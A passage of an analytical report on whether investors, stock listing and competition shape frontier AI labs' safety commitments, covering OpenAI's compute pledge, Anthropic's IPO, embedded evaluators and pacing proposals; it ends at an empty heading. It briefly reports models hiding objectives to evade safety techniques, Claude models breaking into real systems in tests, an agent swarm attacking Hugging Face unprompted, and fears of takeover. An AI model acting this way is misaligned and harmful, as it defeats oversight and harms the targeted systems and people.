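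Labs also have a commercial reason for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training as examples of commercially sensitive information that the company can't share publicly. A rival that knew how much computing went into each project could guess what was coming next.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log its computing jobs, sort them into work that makes models more capable and everything else, and publish the totals. In their invented example, a racing company uses 66% of its computing for capability research, while a company that has agreed to slow down uses 20%. They accept that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, the error could still exceed a small safety team's entire computing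 budget.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known spending commitment in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work, and disbanded the team ten months later.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the safety team, who all said it never got close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. Managers routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's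 what OpenAI actually spent*.

OpenAI's promise could be read in several ways. If the company had 100,000 chips in July 2023, for example, it could have kept the promise by providing 20,000 chips in each of the four years, or perhaps 5,000 in each, or very few until the last year. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team which of these OpenAI meant. The promise also covered only the computing OpenAI had already secured. If its supply doubled every year, it would have 800,000 chips in the fourth year, and even the full 20,000 would be only 2.5% of them.

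OpenAI later told US senators that it had promised the computing power to AI safety work in general. Computing power that other teams use for safety work would then count too, and outsiders can't check the total unless OpenAI publishes it.

Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of human-level AI had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

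A change of investors can't easily explain this, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor both when OpenAI made the promise and when it closed the team. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, although another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, lost his influence in the company when Altman came back. Investors had pushed for Altman's return, so they may have hurt the team without considering its budget. But ChatGPT was also growing fast, and chips assigned to long-term research couldn't serve customers, so a lab with different shareholders would have faced the same choice.

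After the team closed, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would concentrate more on testing models in development than on theories about controlling future ones. OpenAI doesn't appear to have promised a fixed share of its computing power again. When it restructured in 2025, it said its foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, but it didn't say how much each would get.

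Another 20% figure appeared in August 2026, when Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing a job needs. A job that needs 100 hours of computing would therefore need about 20 more, or a sixth of the new total. OpenAI announced the measures after its models had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one of its upcoming models had shown signs of dangerous hacking ability (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*).

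This may be a larger sum than Superalignment ever received, but it pays for monitoring, which helps catch misbehavior in today's models. Superalignment was supposed to find out how to control future models. OpenAI could also find a cheaper way to monitor, in which case lower spending wouldn't mean less safety.

### Industries where researchers can count the injuries

Factories and nursing homes have enough accidents for researchers to measure how safety changes with a company's finances.

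Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries were more common at American workplaces whose companies had more debt. Bad management could explain both the debt and the injuries, so they also used several methods to isolate the effect of sudden changes in cash. Injury rates rose when companies lost cash and fell when they gained it, even though a windfall doesn't improve a company's management.

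The research also found that companies with more injuries were worth substantially less, so the shareholders don't seem to have profited from the cuts. The companies were short of money and cut spending where the damage would take longest to show.

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines how pressure from the stock market affects workplace safety. Analysts forecast listed companies' profits, and a company's share price often drops if it falls short. A company that only just meets the forecast may have strained to do so. In years when companies only just met forecasts, about 1 in 24 workers suffered an injury or illness, compared with 1 in 27 in other years, a difference of about 12%.

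If poor business conditions were causing the injuries, the worst years should have been those in which companies missed their forecasts. Injuries were instead more common when companies hit their forecasts, so the effort to hit them is a more likely cause. Caskey and Ozel also found signs that companies that hit their forecasts had increased workloads and cut optional spending. The link between hitting forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were strong and where a company's insurance premiums rose more steeply after injury claims.

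The nursing home research deals most directly with a change of owner. Private equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit a few years later. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that nursing homes took in healthier patients after these funds bought them. A simple count of deaths would therefore have made the new owners look better than they were.

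To get around this, the researchers used the distance between patients' homes and the nursing homes. People tend to choose a nursing home nearby, and their distance from a fund-owned one should have little to do with how ill they are. Among patients whose choice depended on distance, going to a fund-owned home raised the death rate by 11%, so if 100 in 1,000 would have died elsewhere, about 111 would have died in fund-owned homes. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell.

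By contrast, *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that injury rates fell by 11% to 15% after private equity funds bought listed companies. This is surprising given the earlier result about debt, since buyouts usually add debt. The new owners may have managed the companies better, or it may have helped that nobody published quarterly forecasts about them any more.

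*The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein and Sheen, 2016) found that restaurant chains in Florida did better in health inspections after private equity funds bought them. The improvement was concentrated in restaurants that the chains ran themselves, and was weaker in those run by franchisees, independent owners who pay to use the brand and don't have to follow all of the new owner's orders. If the funds had picked chains that were already getting cleaner, both kinds of restaurant should have improved by about the same amount. The difference is unusually good evidence that investors influenced how the chains were run and made the food safer.

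### How much of this applies to AI labs

Owners can make a company safer or less safe. One difference between the restaurants and the nursing homes is that diners can walk out of a dirty restaurant, while frail patients can't easily judge their care or move somewhere else. A profit-seeking owner has more reason to fix a problem that customers can see. AI labs have both kinds of problem, but the catastrophic risks are closer to the nursing home case because most of the people at risk aren't customers.

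The comparison with private equity is loose, however, because those funds buy the whole company and can replace its managers immediately. Most investors in frontier labs own small stakes, and Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its founders. The research on cash and forecasts may carry over better. Anthropic has plenty of cash but also very large bills, and since November its share price could fall if it misses a forecast. If Caskey and Ozel's results apply to labs, Anthropic has a reason to rush in the last weeks of a quarter, though a skipped safety test is much harder to detect than a factory injury.

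Catastrophes are also too rare for researchers to judge a lab's owners by counting them. Suppose ten labs each have a 1% chance of a major accident every year. The chance that none of them has one in five years is 61%. If bad owners doubled the annual risk to 2%, that chance would still be 36%. Five years without an accident would therefore be very weak evidence about the owners' effect on safety. Researchers have to study what labs disclose about their precautions instead, but a lab's owners might also affect what it discloses.

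### Why selling shares can make a lab more open

A private lab can tell a few investors about its problems in confidence. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose the important facts in a prospectus, and investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them or leaves out something that matters. After that, the company must publish results every quarter. Regulators don't guarantee that these disclosures are accurate, and the company's main reason to make them so is the threat of a lawsuit. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

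Private shares can also help a company keep its staff quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and it could take back shares they had already earned if they broke the agreement. Some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they were afraid of losing their shares. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. A listed company could write the same clause, but its former staff would have less to lose because they can usually sell their shares on the market.

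*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus contained 69,800 words of risk factors. That is about four and a half times as many as Meta's 15,600 when it went public, but only 1.4 times as many as the 50,400 from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. Quantinuum has no need to disclose risks from rogue AI, so much of the length of Anthropic's section probably reflects legal caution rather than unusual danger.

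Anthropic warned investors that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Nolan quotes the company's admission that models have learned to get around some safety techniques by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

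The prospectus described how four Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, which Anthropic had already reported in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The bigger news was the hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills that Anthropic had to disclose to investors, even though it calls computing information commercially sensitive. It didn't have to disclose what share of that computing goes to safety.

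In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus counts harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions people losing skills by depending on it. He wants the company to publish a second document about risks to the public. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but he says its disclosures describe effort and not results.

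Securities law requires a prospectus in order to protect people who buy shares, so a danger that would never affect the share price doesn't have to appear in it. Chakravorti has a register to promote, and some of his examples, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm, have little to do with Anthropic. He also argues that harm to the public may eventually cost shareholders money through lawsuits or lost customers. If so, the gap between the two documents would be smaller than he suggests.

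Listing can also discourage candor. Anthropic warned that its own public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". Warning of a danger in the prospectus helps protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, but giving the same warning in a speech might help someone else sue it. Mowshowitz notes that the long filing mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly. A listed lab is likely to be thorough about anything that could hurt its investors, and perhaps more guarded about other risks.

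### Do a lab's scores depend on its owners?

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their promises to the White House. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table lists some of these scores with each company's owners at the time.

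| Company | Owners | White House promises | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private investors, under a charity's control | 83% (highest) | Between 8% and 34% |
| Anthropic | Private investors, including Amazon and Google | At least 60% | 34% (highest) |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Public shareholders | At least 60% | Between 8% and 34% |
| Meta | Public shareholders, under its founder's control | At least 60% | Between 8% and 34% |
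| Cohere | Private investors | Outside the top six | 8% (lowest) |
| Apple | Public shareholders | 13% (lowest) | Not scored |

The best and worst safety frameworks both came from private companies. The White House study covered ten publicly traded companies and six private ones. Four of the publicly traded companies and two of the private ones were among the six top scorers. On protecting model weights from theft, three of the publicly traded companies and two of the private ones scored above zero. Neither comparison shows much difference between the two groups.

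But the numbers are also too small to rule out a difference. In the earlier example, four of the five labs with patient investors published their test results, compared with one of the five with impatient investors. If chance alone decided which five labs published, the patient group would still include at least four of them about 10% of the time. If the true rates of publishing were 60% for one type of owner and 40% for the other, a study would need nearly 100 companies of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

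A larger sample of companies would reduce the effect of chance, but not the effect of other differences between them. The six companies that scored highest on the White House promises were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety. Companies that signed the promises early also tended to score higher. Apple signed a year after the first group, so it had less time to act before the scoring ended. Four yes-or-no differences, such as whether a founder is in control or whether the company sells mainly to businesses, produce 16 possible combinations. Ten companies can't fill all of them, so most companies have no close match with a different kind of owner.

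The framework scores are low for every kind of owner, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion, so labs could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices. They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let all of them lower their standards together. This practice looks more like an effect of competition than of shareholder influence.

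Both studies graded published documents. A lab could publish a fine framework and ignore it, so someone has to look inside.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

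| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Who publishes | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| What the lab can keep out | Some confidential information | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by staff | Non-public information, and any result about internal-only models |

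Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still remove much of the evidence behind them. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions and the reason for them.

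METR's access still revealed something the public couldn't have known. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a lot but hadn't yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its best estimate was just under a twofold speedup, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, and a court would be unlikely to punish it. It was also a modest claim about capability from a company about to sell shares, which doesn't fit the idea that labs always exaggerate to attract investors.

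OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation, but the public won't see any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include its most powerful ones.

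Apollo Research is examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the terms, under which OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. An employee's claim that managers ignored a warning may therefore never appear in the report, though Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

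Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, but an evaluator has a conflict of interest if the company it is assessing might buy it for billions. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

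Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

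Investors aren't known to have asked for these programs or opposed them. Altman made his promise after the Hugging Face incident and after Anthropic had made a similar one, so competition seems to have made OpenAI more open, at least in what it has promised. Anthropic says it also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. Anthropic gave more access than OpenAI did. Unlike OpenAI, it was about to list its shares, but it had also been working with METR for a year on reviews of its risk reports. With only two labs to compare, we can't tell which of these factors mattered.

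By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing about what they had agreed to. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the work as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

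## Effects on the pace of development and release

Promises to slow development or delay a release are probably the hardest safety commitments for a lab to keep. Other commitments have drawbacks too, since a safety team costs money and a critical report is embarrassing, but a lab that holds back a model can lose customers to a rival within weeks. If investors weaken any safety commitments, they have the most reason to weaken the ones that cause delay.

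In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training, and in September its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. Both events happened close to the time of a large sale of shares, but the timing doesn't show that investors caused either.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, committed the company, regardless of what other labs did, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the safety standards the models' abilities required.

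Anthropic replaced the framework on February 24, 2026. According to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (Perrigo, 2026), the company promised to delay development only if its leaders thought that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If it was level with or behind its rivals, it could keep training even without adequate safeguards. The new framework also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

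Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it didn't make sense to adopt safety commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". If the most careful lab stops and the others don't, the less careful labs will build the most powerful models, and the careful lab will have less influence over how the industry behaves.

Competition alone can't explain why Anthropic dropped the promise in 2026, although Kaplan's explanation fits the view that competition drives conduct. Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the promise in 2023. Keeping the promise had probably become more disruptive to its business. In 2023 its models were far from the most dangerous levels in the framework, so a promise to stop there had almost no effect on the business. By 2026 its models were much closer, and a pause would have interrupted billions of dollars in sales.

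### The $30 billion round

Anthropic announced its $30 billion funding round on February 12, twelve days before it changed the framework. Any investors who wanted the promise removed would have had the most power before they invested. SoftBank used that power at OpenAI by making part of its funding conditional on a restructuring. No similar condition is known for Anthropic's round, though investors could have asked for the change in private or known that it was coming.

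The timing of the new framework and the $30 billion round could easily be a coincidence. Anthropic announced three large rounds between September 2025 and May 2026, so a policy change on a random day in that period would have had about a 45% chance of falling within a month of one. A framework and a round of that size also take a long time to prepare, so the order of the announcements is weak evidence of the order of the decisions.

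Investors also kept buying into Anthropic while the promise was in force, and its valuation rose from a reported $4.1 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026. They had little reason to ask Anthropic to drop the promise, either because they didn't mind it or because they doubted Anthropic would keep it.

The change is some evidence against the view that safety promises attract investors who defend them. If any of Anthropic's early backers objected, they didn't prevent it. By then they owned a much smaller share of the company, and the latest investors had bought in when it was already selling successful products.

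The law may have mattered too. California had just begun requiring large labs to follow their published frameworks, which made it riskier to promise unconditionally to stop. This is speculative, and the state's fines are too small to worry a company of Anthropic's size. The prospect of a shareholder lawsuit over a broken promise might have worried it more.

Critics raised the decision again in November, during the week of the public offering. A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organizers also cited the dropped promise. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven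 Pinker. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

The statement is good evidence that many informed people distrust Anthropic's safety claims, but it doesn't show that investors are to blame. A founder who believes the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead would also race to build self-improving AI.

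### A plan to slow down together

On September 12, Dario Amodei called for labs to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been speeding up AI research since about that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

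His plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators access like an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances.
3. The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's.

The evaluators were the only thing Anthropic committed to without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that a coordinated plan would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A shareholder reading this carefully would have found no promise to release any model later than planned.

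*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that other leaders quickly agreed with Dario Amodei's proposal. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within an hour. Sam Altman agreed that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was right but the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the proposal was a bid for favorable regulation or an election trick.

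Over the summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system for slowing AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. The signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which have very different owners, so the petition supports the view that competition sets the pace more than investors do. But employees may know more about the race between labs than about what investors tell the labs' chief executives.

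OpenAI's conduct that summer is a partial exception. Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced the company to pause its model training. Evidently, a lab can pause training after a serious scare, even with competitors close behind.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition from China, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as other obstacles to an agreement among the labs. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition rules to work on safety, but this statement did not commit the company to slowing down first.

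### Altman's reason for staying private

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Fortune published an interview in which Altman said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public in 2026. He said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

Altman's decision to put off the listing is unusual support for the idea that public shareholders make caution harder, because he had been preparing to sell them shares. If he thought they would accept long delays for safety, he would have had less reason to put it off.

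He also had commercial reasons to delay the listing. At the end of July, Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion, while OpenAI's had passed $40 billion that month. Investors would have compared the two companies if they had listed at about the same time, and safety is a more flattering reason to give for a delay than lower revenue. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, so it could probably afford to wait.

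A private lab still depends on investors to fund its next round, but by staying private, OpenAI avoided having a share price that changes every day and quarterly results that the whole market can judge.

### A possible release before the offering

Six days after Amodei's essay, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum (Wang, Hu and Vinn, 2026, *Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and some investors were questioning whether Anthropic was still the leading supplier of AI to businesses.

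Some investors were worried about Anthropic, and customers' spending had given them some reason to be. Among companies that use the expense platform Ramp, Astra accounted for about 13% of AI spending, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. Developers on another platform, OpenRouter, spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. Other investors told Reuters they weren't concerned, because Anthropic had a large lead and big companies are slow to change suppliers.

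This story comes closer than any other report from that autumn to showing investors and a release decision affecting each other, but its sources said that Anthropic was considering a release, not that it had moved a date forward. One of them said the company was still evaluating the model's safety. The story didn't quote any investor asking for the model.

The effects of competition and investors are hard to separate, because investors worry about competition. Suppose a rival's new model takes 5% of a lab's customers. Managers would want to respond even if they owned all the shares. But if they are about to sell $80 billion of shares, the lost customers could reduce both next year's revenue and the price of the offering. In that case, investors make the lab more sensitive to competition, even if none of them mentions a release date.

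Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. That was more than seven weeks after the Reuters story, and it isn't clear whether these were the models the sources meant. A company about to go public has a reason to show off its best product, but a lab that releases new models every few months will often have one ready around then anyway.

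### Did talk of slowing down lower the price?

The table compares what Anthropic said and did with what investors were prepared to pay.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Valuation or share price |
|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slowdown | About $2 trillion under discussion |
| October 14 | Anthropic briefs investors on its finances | Talks fall to $1.4–1.5 trillion |
| November 5 | The Nasdaq 100 index falls 6.4% | Talks fall to $1.2–1.3 trillion |
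| November 9 | Anthropic releases new models | No reported change |
| November 10 | Anthropic publishes its first price range | $70–78 a share, or about $1.3–1.4 trillion |
| November 18 | Anthropic sets the final price | $83 a share, or $1.5 trillion |
| November 30 | Anthropic says it has delayed training | Just under $99 a share in early trading |

The figures for the October and early November talks come from *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion as Major Investors Balk* (2026), which relays reports by Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. These figures are less reliable than the prices Anthropic published.

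Investors were still discussing a $2 trillion valuation in early October, about three weeks after the essay, and the figure fell only after the financial briefing. If the essay's call for a slowdown had frightened these investors, the figure should have fallen sooner. *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say* (Vinn and Sen, 2026) also mentions wider concern about the rising cost of financing AI.

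Randall reports that AI-related shares fell around the world on the Monday after the essay because investors feared that a slowdown could hurt companies across the industry. If every lab slowed down, a chipmaker would sell fewer chips, while a leading lab could keep its position. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would count the labs' statements against them because, he said, the labs weren't offering to stop training models or stop increasing their computing power.

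Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the labs' pledges to slow down had worried some startups that depend on them. A startup that builds its product on Claude may have planned on the next model being much better. A lab could therefore lose business by promising to slow down, even if its shareholders don't mind.

Anthropic's prospectus warned that its precautions could slow improvements in its models. Investors had read that warning, and probably at least one of Amodei's essays, before they agreed to pay more than the first price range. The new models probably don't explain the increase either, because Anthropic released them a day before it published the range, but investors may have needed a few days to find out how good the models were.

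In *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026), two investment professionals expressed reservations about buying Anthropic's shares, but neither objected to the company's caution. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald called the valuation "too rich for our tastes" and mentioned doubts about the size of the market and Anthropic's ability to fend off rivals. The money manager Ken Fisher warned against buying because better times to buy a company's shares often come long after it lists.

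The high price still says less about investors' tolerance of caution than it appears to. Suppose an investor thinks a lab is worth $1.5 trillion if nobody slows down, $1.45 trillion if every lab slows down together and $1 trillion if it slows down alone. After hearing its chief executive call for a slowdown, the investor gives the joint slowdown a 25% chance and the solitary one a 5% chance. The lab is then worth:

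70% × $1.5 trillion + 25% × $1.45 trillion + 5% × $1 trillion = about $1.46 trillion

That is 2.5% less than before, a discount too small to detect when the valuations under discussion were moving by hundreds of billions of dollars. If the investor thought there was a 50% chance that the lab would slow down alone, the value would fall 17%, to $1.25 trillion. Amodei's plan mostly depended on rivals joining in, so the offering didn't test whether investors would pay for a lab that slowed down by itself.

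Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was also boasting to investors of a potential $30 trillion market while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for restraint. Karpf thinks Amodei may be sincere, but argues that an unregulated race for customers and "investor cash" will produce terrible results. Anthropic's message could appeal both to buyers who wanted speed and to those who wanted caution.

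### What happens to companies after they go public

Anthropic is the only American lab founded as an independent AI company to have listed its own shares, and it listed only in November 2026, so research on other industries is a better guide to what a listing might do. Simply comparing listed and private companies would introduce selection effects, because companies that list may, for example, be older or have already finished their most inventive work.

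Shai Bernstein, who helped run the AngelList experiment, found a way around this in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). He studied innovative companies that filed to go public in the United States between 1985 and 2003, some of which later withdrew and stayed private. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the stock market falls in the two months after they file. Such a fall is mostly bad luck and should have little to do with how inventive the company would otherwise have been over the next five years.

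An example with invented numbers shows how this isolates the effect of listing. Suppose 90% of companies go public if the market rises after they file, and 70% do if it falls. Suppose also that the later patents of companies that filed before a rise receive 8% fewer citations on average than those of companies that filed before a fall. The market's movement changed whether a company went public for only 20% of the companies, so those companies must account for the whole difference. Going public therefore reduced their citations by about 40% (8% divided by 20%).

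Bernstein estimated that companies that went public produced roughly as many patents as they would have otherwise, but that other inventors cited those patents about 40% less often, which suggests that the work was less original. Skilled inventors were more likely to leave, and the quality of work by those who stayed declined. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more inventions from outside.

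One explanation is that when stock market investors are judging them, managers choose projects that are less likely to fail. Bernstein found a smaller decline at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove. Anthropic's founders control most general shareholder votes, so they may be less exposed to this pressure than the managers of a typical listed company.

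The study doesn't measure how quickly companies released products. If Anthropic becomes more cautious about unusual research, it might drop risky ideas for making models more capable, and also safety research that won't help sales for years. It could also turn to predictable upgrades and release them more often. The result about inventors is easier to apply, because employees who can sell their shares have less financial reason to stay. But several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before it listed, so the listing itself can't explain those departures.

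Bernstein's method relies on chance events like the Nasdaq 100's fall on November 5. If the fall had continued, Anthropic might have withdrawn its listing for reasons unrelated to its safety policy. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, which seems the natural comparison, may not isolate the effect of the listing, because Altman gave safety as a reason for staying private. Any later difference between the two labs could come from the attitudes behind that decision.

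### A delay after the shares were sold

Less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also proposed a law that would limit how quickly AI can improve itself.

News reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic said it would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't ready. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, and called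 six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic also moved staff. In recent months dozens of technical employees had switched to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 others were leaving the teams that build its models. These transfers are harder to dismiss than a statement of concern because they take working hours away from making the next model more capable.

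The delay counts against the strongest version of the competition view, which holds that no lab can slow down alone. Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its promise to stop, and there are no reports that another lab agreed to a matching delay. The delay also counts against the view that investors prevent caution, because public investors had just bought shares in the company.

Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the early price at $98.85, about 8% above the previous close, and says the shares had dipped below $83 the week before. By these figures, the previous close was about $91.50, so the shares had already gained more than 10% from their low before Amodei published the essay.

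Investors were also reacting to other news. Over the weekend, rumors had spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them and some experts doubted them, but investors could have taken them as a sign that its technology was ahead. The rise of about $7.30 a share added roughly $130 billion to Anthropic's value. On the earlier assumption that a three-month delay would cost about $8.5 billion, a six-week delay would cost a little over $4 billion. An investor considering only that cost would have expected the shares to fall by about 0.2%, which would be impossible to detect on a day when the price moved so much.

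Shareholders couldn't have stopped the delay, because the founders held voting control and the company had huge cash reserves. Their reaction is therefore some evidence that they tolerated the delay, but little evidence of whether they could have prevented it. The financial cost may also appear much later, if a rival releases its model first and customers leave.

### A 14-day wait

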